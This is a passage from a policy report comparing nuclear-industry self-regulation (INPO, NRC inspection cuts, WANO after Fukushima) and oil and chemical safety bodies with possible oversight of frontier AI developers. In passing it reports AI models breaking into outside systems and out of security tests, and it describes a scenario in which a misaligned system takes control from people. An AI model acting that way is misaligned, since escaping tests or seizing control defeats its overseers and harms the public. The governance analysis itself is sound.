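Engineering inspections will shrink the most, falling by about four-fifths from an average of 280 hours a year under the previous four-year cycle. These inspections look for design errors and worn equipment that may not matter until an accident. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) defended annual visits, arguing that inspectors are checking how close equipment is to failing, so most findings will look minor. Crowell also wanted to keep annual visits, at least until the NRC had reviewed how well they worked.

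Nieh, the NRC's chairman, proposed the three-year interval and argued that inspectors could sample engineering work during other inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Wright agreed. The fifth commissioner, Weaver, wrote in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the new inspection should run for two years before it moved to a three-year cycle. The NRC will review the change after 24 months. If it spreads the inspections evenly, about a third of sites will not have had one by then.

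The staff had a statistical case for abolishing the problem-resolution team. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the relevant procedure, 12 of them white. None of those 12 came from the team's visits. Crowell replied that this argument misrepresented the team's purpose, which is to judge whether a plant's system for fixing problems works before anything serious happens.

The commissioners kept the team but cut it from four people to two and limited it to reviewing the corrective action programme. Inspectors can still examine how a plant uses lessons from elsewhere, how it audits itself, and whether anything discourages staff from raising concerns, but only as optional samples. If inspectors skip these samples, the NRC will have less first-hand knowledge of these areas, some of which INPO evaluates in private.

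The commissioners also approved the higher threshold for recording a finding, under which most faults count as minor if the equipment can still do its job. The staff had considered options ranging from no change to abolishing green findings. They conceded that fewer published findings might reduce outsiders' confidence, and that lighter inspection might take longer to reveal a plant's decline. One of the NRC's four regional offices declined to endorse the staff's paper.

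Under changes the commissioners approved in January, several white findings together no longer move a reactor from the second column of the Action Matrix to the third. A white finding also no longer affects the reactor's column if the licensee identified the problem itself, although the NRC still does a follow-up inspection.

This second change rewards owners for looking for problems, but it may also give them credit for problems that INPO finds. Under the 2007 agreement, a violation found through an INPO evaluation counted as one the utility had found itself. If that term is still in force, a plant could have a white problem that INPO found and remain in the top column.

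### Was INPO a reason for the 2026 cuts?

The NRC's official explanation for the cuts does not rely on INPO. The agency cited plants' improved safety record, changes in technology and two political instructions. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress asked for a more efficient inspection programme, and in an executive order of May 2025, President Trump told the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactors. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners' formal instructions to the staff, shows that they also wanted to move inspectors into licensing work. These reasons are enough to explain the cuts.

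Nieh's own arguments come closer to treating INPO as a substitute. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (Nieh, December 2025) warned the other commissioners against asking staff for more objective ways to evaluate safety culture. Nieh wrote that the NRC had few specialists in the subject and already knew enough from its own inspectors, its policy and "industry organizations who more closely monitor" safety culture. Nieh did not name INPO but presumably meant it. The following April, Camacho reported that Nieh had justified the plan to reduce inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture was very robust. The same article reported Nieh's praise for INPO's intrusive reviews.

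Crowell also values INPO but wrote that its work should complement the NRC's independent oversight, not replace it. Crowell and Nieh disagree about whether a public regulator should do less because of work it cannot direct or publish. Nieh's position is easier to defend for safety culture, where the NRC has little expertise, than for engineering, where it has its own specialists and legal standards to check against.

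Crowell also recalled the Kemeny Commission's criticism that the NRC had put licensing ahead of overseeing plants already running. The agency now has another wave of new reactors to license and is moving staff toward that work.

Marzano made the most direct official link between the cuts and INPO. Marzano argued that the NRC should check whether its agreement with INPO was still adequate, since the agency would now rely more on plants to find and correct their own problems. The commissioners adopted Marzano's proposal to do this after an assessment due in December 2028, so the lighter programme will have run for more than two years before the check.

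INPO may also have contributed to the cuts without anyone intending it. If its evaluations made plants safer, they improved the record that the NRC used to justify inspecting less. But both INPO and the NRC were overseeing plants during those years, so the record is poor evidence of how plants will perform with much less NRC inspection. The NRC's staff acknowledged that they could not calculate how many hours of inspection a given level of performance requires.

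### Later changes and the wait for results

The NRC is changing how it conducts security inspections as well as how long they last. It now runs mock attacks on plants with its own adversary force. After the current three-year cycle, it will instead watch an exercise that the plant conducts. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the replacement a "stage-managed event" in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*.

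The commissioners have also given up their routine vote on changes to the Reactor Oversight Process. Staff can now make changes and inform the commissioners, sometimes in notes that the NRC does not release, according to Morgan Lewis. A future cut might therefore come without published votes like those that let readers compare Nieh's reasoning with Crowell's.

In September 2026 the NRC proposed to reduce routine reporting and change what plants must report about defects and non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). If the final rule leads plants to report fewer events to the NRC while INPO keeps its own reporting rules, more of what the industry knows about its mistakes will be available only to INPO's members.

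It is too early to tell whether the inspection cuts have done any harm, and the main assessment is not due until December 2028. Crowell asked for staff to explain by the end of 2026 how they would measure the effects, but the commissioners' joint instructions do not include his request. The instructions do allow staff to restore inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", but by then it would be too late to prevent the decline.

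### Who watches a company outside INPO?

The commissioners could at least assume in March 2026 that INPO was evaluating every plant affected by the cuts. INPO is optional for new reactor companies, so the commissioners cannot assume that it evaluates them.

Of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme, Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers that April, and Oklo told Camacho that it hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy would not say whether they planned to join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. INPO had confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside its supplier programme and was in early talks with another five, so the pilot companies may be less engaged than newcomers in general.

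The supplier programme is also a much looser tie than membership. TerraPower was already in the programme when it announced on 21 July 2026 that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, the first advanced-reactor company to become one. Nuclear News reported that it joined for its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor. TerraPower plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, so INPO has time to influence how it trains staff and prepares to run the plant.

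Who oversees a company that stays out of INPO depends on what it is building. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) describes the pilot programme, which lets companies test reactors at federal sites under the Energy Department's authorisation, so the department is the main overseer of those tests. A company that wants to run a commercial reactor needs an NRC licence and will face NRC inspection. But the agency is still designing its oversight of advanced reactors, and its staff have not decided whether to require resident inspectors for them.

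A small reactor may not justify two full-time inspectors, especially if it holds much less radioactive material than a large one. But a small plant outside INPO could then have neither an inspector on site every day nor visits from experienced operators of other plants. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one, so they may need such visits more than established utilities do.

The companies and the regulator also seem to be waiting for each other. An adviser to Aalo told Camacho that the company could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it understood how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Nieh said the NRC was still discussing what it would mean if new companies were not part of INPO. Insurers may persuade some companies to join, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. That pressure will be weaker for a company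 that needs little insurance or can buy it elsewhere.

The safety record behind the March cuts comes from large reactors whose owners all belong to INPO, so it is no evidence about companies like these. The NRC applied the cuts only to those reactors and can still set a different level of inspection for newcomers. Under the 1993 training rule, a plant can use INPO's accreditation to show that it complies, and the NRC inspects the training programme itself if the plant has no accreditation. The agency could do the same for the rest of a plant's work by giving companies outside INPO more public inspection than members get. That would protect the public without making membership of a private body compulsory, and it would give hesitant companies a reason to join.

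## Which conditions did the arrangement depend on, and does frontier AI meet them?

INPO's admirers have long thought that other industries could copy it. In August 2010, four months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, Marvin Fertel, then president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, told Claims Journal that parts of the model had to be transferable. Oil companies later set up their own safety body. The chemical industry had started a safety programme in 1989, and nuclear operators around the world belong to WANO, which works much as INPO does. None of the three had all of INPO's features, so their records give some idea of which features mattered, though the comparisons are imperfect because the industries differ in many other ways.

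*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues for applying the nuclear experience to AI. It draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and argues that voluntary initiatives can apply AI developers' own expertise and resources to new risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI with four fields and finds nuclear energy the closest parallel, because an accident in either could cost more than the industry could pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that frontier models need scarce chips and huge data centres, so oversight can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. These are good reasons to want an INPO for AI, but it is harder to say whether rival developers would submit to one.

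### A shared fate

Utilities let competitors' employees criticise their plants because they believed that one company's accident could ruin them all. Michael Morris of American Electric Power said "We sink or swim together" in 2010.

The American chemical industry had the same worry in the 1980s. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Accidents caused much of the decline, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

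King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the best-known test of whether Responsible Care worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

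The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their line of business, and they then improved more slowly than firms that stayed out. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but the extra progress came almost entirely from non-members. The difference between members and non-members stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That method uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to find a significant difference. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

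The programme had no outside inspectors. Members assessed themselves, set their own targets and reported their progress to the association, which had expelled nobody. King and Lenox also point to a problem with the shared fate itself. The companies shared a reputation, and a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. Two years later, a defender told the *Duke Chronicle*, Duke University's student newspaper, that the industry had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

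Oil companies had even clearer proof than the utilities that one company's accident could hurt them all. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government stopped all deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with the spill. Yet the safety body the oil companies created was much weaker than INPO. A common threat seems to be enough to make companies set up a safety body, but not enough to make them give it any real power.

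AI developers are less affected by one another's accidents. As of December 2026, no AI incident appears to have led a government to halt every developer's work, the way the drilling moratorium halted every deepwater rig. A business that loses confidence in one company's model can often switch to another's within days, so a modest incident may even help the responsible company's rivals. Kierans and colleagues, however, have in mind a catastrophe in which a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes control from people. That would hurt every developer along with everyone else, but the prospect can motivate a company only as far as its managers believe it could happen.

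### A shared bill and an insurer that reads the grades

Reddy, who has written about applying the Price-Anderson Act's shared accident payments to AI, argues that the payments gave every reactor operator a stake in the others' safety practices. NEIL strengthens the incentive to operate safely by charging lower premiums to plants with good INPO ratings.

But sharing losses did not by itself make utilities inspect one another. Mutual insurance in the nuclear industry began in 1973 with NEIL's forerunner, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, and INPO was founded only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill suggested that oil companies, too, might have to report their safety audit scores to their insurers and boards.

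Responsible Care gave insurers no such role. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because a company could point to it after an accident as evidence that it had taken care. An AI club's published standards could protect its members in the same way, but they could also be used in court as evidence against a developer that fell below them. Following a weak standard might not protect a developer either. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though most tugs lacked one.

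No general law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Insurers have also been looking for ways to limit what they might owe. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. No insurer appears to cover almost every AI developer and set premiums by a common set of grades, as NEIL does for nuclear plants.

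Congress could make AI developers share the bill for an accident, but with so few developers, each share would be large. A $4.5 billion bill comes to about $47 million for each US reactor, but ten AI companies would owe $450 million each, and five would owe $900 million each. Bills that large would give every company a strong reason to watch the others, but the pool could fall short because the company that caused the accident might be bankrupt. It is also unclear how to divide the bill. The nuclear law counts large reactors equally, but AI has no such obvious unit, and dividing by computing power, revenue or number of users would give very different shares.

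### Little competition over the thing inspected

When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in territories where they had no rival, so showing another company how to maintain a pump did not put them at a competitive disadvantage. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, list this weak competition among the differences between INPO and Responsible Care.

INPO has also survived more competition than its founders faced. It kept evaluating reactors after utilities sold them to companies that competed on price. A well-run reactor doesn't take many customers from another one, because both normally produce as much as they can. So competing companies can belong to a group like INPO, as long as the methods that keep them safe don't also win them customers.

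Companies can also neglect safety without any rival pressing them. The oil spill commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at BP's well. Each had a less risky alternative, and seven of the nine decisions saved time. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plants, told its engineers in the mid-1990s that it would build another nuclear plant only if the plant could compete on cost with the newest thermal power stations. TEPCO later admitted that it did not actively pursue safety improvements to its plants during that period.

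Banking is perhaps a closer match for AI than nuclear power is, since banks compete hard and a failure at one can damage the rest. Taylor and Wolak (2012) compared safety regulation in finance and nuclear power and thought the American nuclear industry's recent record looked better. Regulators can close banks, so having a regulator with that power is evidently not enough on its own. But the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from competition.

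In frontier AI, much of the knowledge that matters for safety also helps companies win customers. The way a company trains a model strongly affects both how capable it is and how it behaves. An evaluator on loan from a rival would therefore need to examine what the company most wants to hide. An AI club could use only permanent staff, but it would then lose what INPO gains from borrowed employees and visiting peers.

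A company that delays a model can also lose business to its competitors. RAND, a research organisation that studied security rules in industries including nuclear power and chemicals, writes that competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate for AI security. Antitrust law might be another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another for breaking a joint agreement. Rivals that agreed to hold back an unsafe model might have to convince the authorities that they were not simply limiting competition.

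Developers could still share some knowledge easily. If someone finds a new way to steal a model, every developer benefits from hearing about it, and the company that reports the theft reveals little about how it trains its models. An exchange of incident reports is therefore more realistic than full peer evaluations.

### Similar machines and an agreed idea of good operation

All large American power reactors use ordinary water for cooling and come in two main types, so a lesson about a pump at one plant is often useful at dozens of others. INPO's evaluators can also compare what they see with decades of experience of how a good plant runs.

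But people who agree on what to look for may also overlook the same things. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the emergency equipment at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and several reactors melted down. WANO had reviewed the plant twice before the accident, and so had the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), the country's industry body. WANO had also reviewed TEPCO's head office.

These reviews found plenty to improve, mainly in operations, maintenance and radiation control. But a design flaw destroyed the plant by letting a single flood disable all the important safety equipment. A small warning came in 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into a building at Unit 1 and stopped an emergency generator. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) argues that TEPCO and its regulator could have prevented the accident by following international best practice.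 But WANO's reviews did not yet cover design, and emergency preparedness was not a core subject.

TEPCO also made poor use of what the reviewers did find. Its account of the accident describes a nuclear division where some review or audit always seemed to be under way. Staff tried to avoid receiving findings, and when they received one, they dealt with it neatly and rarely asked what had caused it. A finding on radiation control went to the radiation specialists, and nobody else learned from it. The Taipei Times (2012) reported the company's acknowledgment that it had obsessed over minor problems to improve its operating record while neglecting severe accidents, which suggests that a utility can satisfy its peers and still be badly unprepared.

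In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk given five months after the accident, WANO's managing director asked the audience, "Did WANO fail?" (Felgate, 2011). His slides contain no direct answer, but in them he conceded that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting their damage. After the tsunami, WANO asked its members to check their own defences. The most common gap, noted 218 times, was equipment that would be needed after an earthquake but did not meet earthquake standards. TEPCO's peers had overlooked some of the same dangers as TEPCO. WANO planned to add emergency preparedness and fuel storage to its reviews and to take some role in design questions.

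Japan's nuclear industry began peer reviews without an INPO. After a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, 36 companies formed a network to review one another, which JANTI absorbed in 2005. In November 2012 the industry reorganised JANTI into the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on INPO. TEPCO's record suggests why the industry wanted a stronger body. Reviewers could record a weakness, but nobody made senior managers ask what had caused it. Most of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so it is hard to judge the new institute by plant performance.

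AI developers do not share even an incomplete standard, and AI has no metric comparable to the scram rate for reactors. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that six companies published or updated safety frameworks around the time of an international AI summit in early 2025, each with its own name and contents. A company that writes its own framework also decides what counts as too dangerous. Members of Responsible Care could similarly choose their own targets.

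The technology also changes quickly. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the few companies able to train frontier models did so once or twice a year. At that pace, a developer would train two to four new models between INPO-style visits two years apart. A report issued six months after the visit, as INPO's final reports are, might describe a model the developer had already replaced.

An AI club could respond by evaluating the company instead of the model. It could ask whether staff report bad test results, whether managers listen, and whether anyone has the authority to delay a release. These habits should change more slowly than the models do. INPO evaluates much the same things at nuclear plants, and this is probably the most transferable part of its method. But nuclear researchers could at least check their judgements of a plant's culture against its scrams, and AI researchers have no agreed equivalent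 measure.

### Everyone inside

Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, so a weak operator cannot avoid evaluation by not joining, as it can in offshore oil.

In January 2011 the oil spill commission recommended a private safety institute that would audit companies and bring their leaders together to compare records. The commission also proposed an independent review after five years. If the institute had improved safety, the government might make membership compulsory for anyone who wanted to drill. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety but left membership optional.

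By May 2016 the Center had 14 well operators among its members, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. That was fewer than one in five of the industry's operators, who numbered about 75 according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The National Academies suggested that the annual cost and regular audits might be deterring companies, and wanted the industry to consider compulsory membership. Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied that members already accounted for a large share of spending and working hours, and that anyone could use the Center's tools, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*.

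The Center later cut its fee to a nominal amount, and smaller companies joined. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) put its members' share of production at about 60 per cent. By 2024 they accounted for 78 per cent of activity, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. But Cox, the company with by far the most violations that year, was not taking part. This is only one case, but it shows how a programme can cover most of an industry's activity and still miss the operators that most need scrutiny.

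In the chemical industry, the dirtier firms had been more likely to join. The difference may be that Responsible Care let companies assess themselves, while the Center required audits. A bad performer could improve its image through self-assessment with little effort, but it had more reason to avoid an audit. A voluntary club with real inspections may therefore fail to attract the companies it most needs, unless an insurer or a regulator pushes them to join.

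Universal membership also does not guarantee that every plant is reviewed regularly or reports its events. Every commercial nuclear operator in the world belonged to WANO in 2011, but 21 stations had missed its target of a review every six years, and some of them had gone 10 to 13 years without one. About 30 reactors reported no events to WANO.

Frontier AI looks promising here at first, since a club of five to ten companies would be easy to assemble and governments could put pressure on any that refused to join. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply of advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government could let only companies that accept oversight buy chips in large quantities, which would put roughly the same pressure on AI companies as the clean-up insurance requirement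 puts on nuclear plants.

But Belfield also says that controlling chips would matter less if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with much less computing power, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Open-weight models are already a problem, because once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. An INPO for AI could evaluate the company that released the model but could do little about what others did with it.

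The other gap is that an American club would not cover foreign developers. Nuclear power has always had the same problem, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima happened outside INPO's reach. American utilities could tolerate this partly because a Japanese reactor does not compete with theirs for customers, whereas a Chinese AI developer may well compete with an American one. Members of the club could lose customers every month they spent fixing a model, and fear of that would give them a constant reason to argue for weaker standards.

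### Inspectors who do not speak for the industry

INPO leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Wallace lists INPO's independence from both the companies and the NRC among the main reasons for its success. The oil spill commission also insisted that oil companies keep lobbying separate from safety work. It thought the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", in a passage quoted by Oil Change International, a group critical of the industry. API was the obvious host for the new institute because it had been writing technical standards since 1924, but it worked by consensus, which tends to favour standards that every member can already meet, and it had a record of opposing tougher safety rules.

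The industry put the Center for Offshore Safety inside API anyway. Twelve years later it was still not fully independent, though it belonged to API's technical side and was kept separate from the lobbying. The National Academies saw an advantage in this, because the Center did not have to pay for its own administration and could spend its money on safety. It is hard to tell whether the tie to API has made drilling less safe, but it may have made outsiders less willing to trust the Center. That trust matters more for a body that keeps some of its findings private.

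Independence would be difficult in AI even without a trade association. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies an AI club would inspect, and many own shares in them. An engineer on loan from one developer could gain financially if a harsh report delayed a competitor's product. Permanent staff would avoid that conflict, but INPO attracts experts by matching industry pay, and matching pay at the leading AI developers would cost far more.

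The small number of frontier AI companies creates another difficulty. INPO has 22 members, so the average member provides less than 5 per cent of the dues. With five to ten equal members, each would provide 10 to 20 per cent. One angry chief executive could do a lot of damage by withdrawing their company, and the staff would know this when they wrote their reports.

### A regulator that can stop the work

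If a plant's owner ignores INPO, the NRC can still shut the plant. King and Lenox use Rees's phrase for this, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Responsible Care had nothing comparable, and a board member of the chemical association described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox suggest that an industry club may need penalties from informed outsiders to keep members from taking advantage of it. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nuclear power also had far fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

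Japan is a warning against relying on this power alone. In 2002 TEPCO disclosed that it had covered up problems in inspection records. The regulator found that the company had also cheated in an official test at Fukushima Daiichi, and ordered one reactor there to shut down for a year. By April 2003 all of TEPCO's reactors were shut down for checks, and its president and five other executives had resigned. Although the regulator had used its strongest power, TEPCO was still not ready for a tsunami eight years later.

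The threat of a shutdown may even have made TEPCO less open. In its account of the accident, TEPCO says that the regulator's demands after each discovery of cracking forced long shutdowns, and that this was one reason for the cover-ups. The company also avoided discussing severe accidents. DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012) describes a "latent fear" that admitting the need for new safety measures would mean closing plants until the company had installed them. An AI developer likewise has a reason not to run a test if a bad result might lead a government to withdraw the developer's best model. INPO's confidentiality is partly an answer to this problem, because a company can admit a weakness to INPO without immediately putting its licence at risk.

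Governments have less power to stop AI developers than the NRC has to stop a plant. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. The United States has no general licence for frontier models that it could revoke, so it has to use other powers, such as export controls. Control over sales may also come too late. A reactor earns money only while it is running, which the NRC can easily see. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that AI companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, partly to build the next ones, and outside regulators may not know. Belfield would have companies notify the government before a large training run, with official approval a possible later step. A regulator whose approval was required could stop dangerous work before a company had anything to sell.

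### The conditions side by side

The last column rates the evidence that each condition mattered to safety in the industries compared.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after one firm's accident | Strong; owners feared that one accident could ruin them all | Partial; a catastrophe would hurt everyone, but a smaller incident may help rivals | Moderate that it starts a club; chemicals and oil show that it does not make the club effective |
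| Pooled liability and an insurer that acts on ratings | Present since early in INPO's history | Absent | Weak; the incentive is clear, but no comparison isolates its effect |
| Little competition over what inspectors examine | Mostly present, even after some owners began to compete on price | Absent; training methods affect both safety and sales | Weak to moderate; INPO survived price competition |
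| Similar technology and agreed standards | Present, with serious gaps before Fukushima | Mostly absent; models change quickly and developers write their own frameworks | Moderate; Fukushima shows that the content of the standards matters too |
| Near-total membership | Complete in the United States | Possible among the largest American developers; unlikely for foreign and open-weight ones | Moderate; the Center for Offshore Safety left out the worst violator of 2024 |
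| Expert staff independent of members | Mostly present, though members fund INPO and lend it staff | Difficult; the experts work for a few rich companies and often own shares in them | Weak; mostly argument and the judgement of official inquiries |
| A regulator able to shut a member down | Present | Partial; some power over sales, less over training and internal use | Moderate; Responsible Care failed without one, but Japan had one before Fukushima |

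## What would a public and a confidential channel look like for frontier AI?

Frontier AI already has parts of both channels. As of December 2026, several governments can demand safety information from AI developers, and the developers exchange some warnings in private. But governments keep most of what they receive confidential, so the public channel is limited. AI also has no equivalent of INPO, since no outside body regularly inspects a whole company and gives it a grade that has consequences.

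### The public overseers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement, in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission can demand documents and access to models, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. The maximum fine for a company with annual sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, about 3,000 times the total fines the NRC proposed in 2025.

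On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest models. It has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of the two companies, whose models broke into outside systems during security tests.

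The AI Office may struggle to check what companies tell it. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Split among five to ten frontier developers, that would be four to eight people each, but the Act also covers many smaller providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

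US states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the website TensorFeed, and a company can face it for breaking its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

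California's AI incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. By contrast, anyone can read a nuclear plant's own report of a sudden shutdown, which names the plant.

The federal government is even more secretive. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for in a model or what it expects of a developer whose model does badly.

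### The private arrangements

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI has to an industry safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which resembles INPO's exchange of event reports. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members.

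Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Some developers also let independent organisations examine their models or safety practices. In both cases, outsiders may see confidential material, but the developer usually decides what to do about a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad one |
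|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, largely from companies' own documents | The AI Office and its advisers; the public sees what the Commission announces | Orders to reduce risks, limits on sale, fines |
| California's SB 53 | No routine inspector; the state relies on companies' reports | State officials; the public sees companies' frameworks and model reports | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No routine inspector; a new state office will receive reports | State officials; the public sees companies' frameworks | Fines |
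| US pre-release framework | The federal government | Not public | No published rule |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody; members exchange information | Members | No formal penalty |
| Government testing institutes | Institute staff | The institute and the developer; sometimes the public | The developer decides |
| Outside audits | People the developer lets in | The developer; sometimes the public | The developer decides |

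### No one evaluates the whole company

Outsiders grade AI companies in public, but mostly on their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' written safety frameworks with practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median company scored 18 per cent. The "peer ceiling", which reflects the best scores any company achieved on the criteria, was 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But a good framework doesn't prove that a company follows it.

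The closest thing to an INPO visit came after one of the 2026 break-ins. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that it notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions. This shows that a developer can let knowledgeable outsiders read sensitive records and publish what they find.

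The investigation was still far smaller than a full INPO evaluation. Three people working for six days could have put in at most 18 person-days. An INPO team of 20 spends about 200 at a plant over two weeks, not counting months of preparation. The investigators also studied only one incident. They did not judge whether OpenAI's managers generally listen to safety staff, and they will not automatically return in two years to check.

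### RAND's four models

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States might fill some of these gaps. It reviews seven sets of security rules in American industries and then sets out four approaches for AI. These approaches are meant to protect models from theft, misuse and tampering, so they would need to be broadened to cover a model that breaks out of a test by itself.

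| Approach | Who runs it | Who checks | Strongest sanction | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and testers | Fines, public naming and suspension of training or release | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of permission to serve federal agencies | Medium |
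| Industry consortium | Developers and technical experts, with non-voting government liaisons | Accredited outside auditors | Loss of certification and public naming | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | No common checker | None | Low |

The ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, but the reasons for them are sensible. Congress could make government standards apply to every high-risk developer. In RAND's example, penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might rise by $5 million a day until the company fixed them, so a month's delay would cost about $160 million. A consortium would have to keep its standards mild enough that companies would join.

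RAND's proposed consortium would be less secretive than INPO. It would list certified models in a public registry and could announce that a member had failed to comply. Mitch and colleagues concede that publicising failures might deter companies from joining. They also found that the industry-led schemes they studied, including one for the electricity grid, still depended on powers that governments had authorised. The AI industry has no such powers.

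Government standards may lead companies to do only the minimum needed to pass, and officials may lack the expertise to keep the rules current. A consortium would have the expertise but little power. RAND presents the two as alternatives, but nuclear power uses both. Under the nuclear model, government inspectors would check that AI companies meet a legal minimum, and an industry body would judge how far each company exceeds it. RAND's consortium would need to change to fill the industry body's role, because a certificate, like an NRC green finding, does not distinguish an excellent company from one that barely passes.

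### Six choices for the designers

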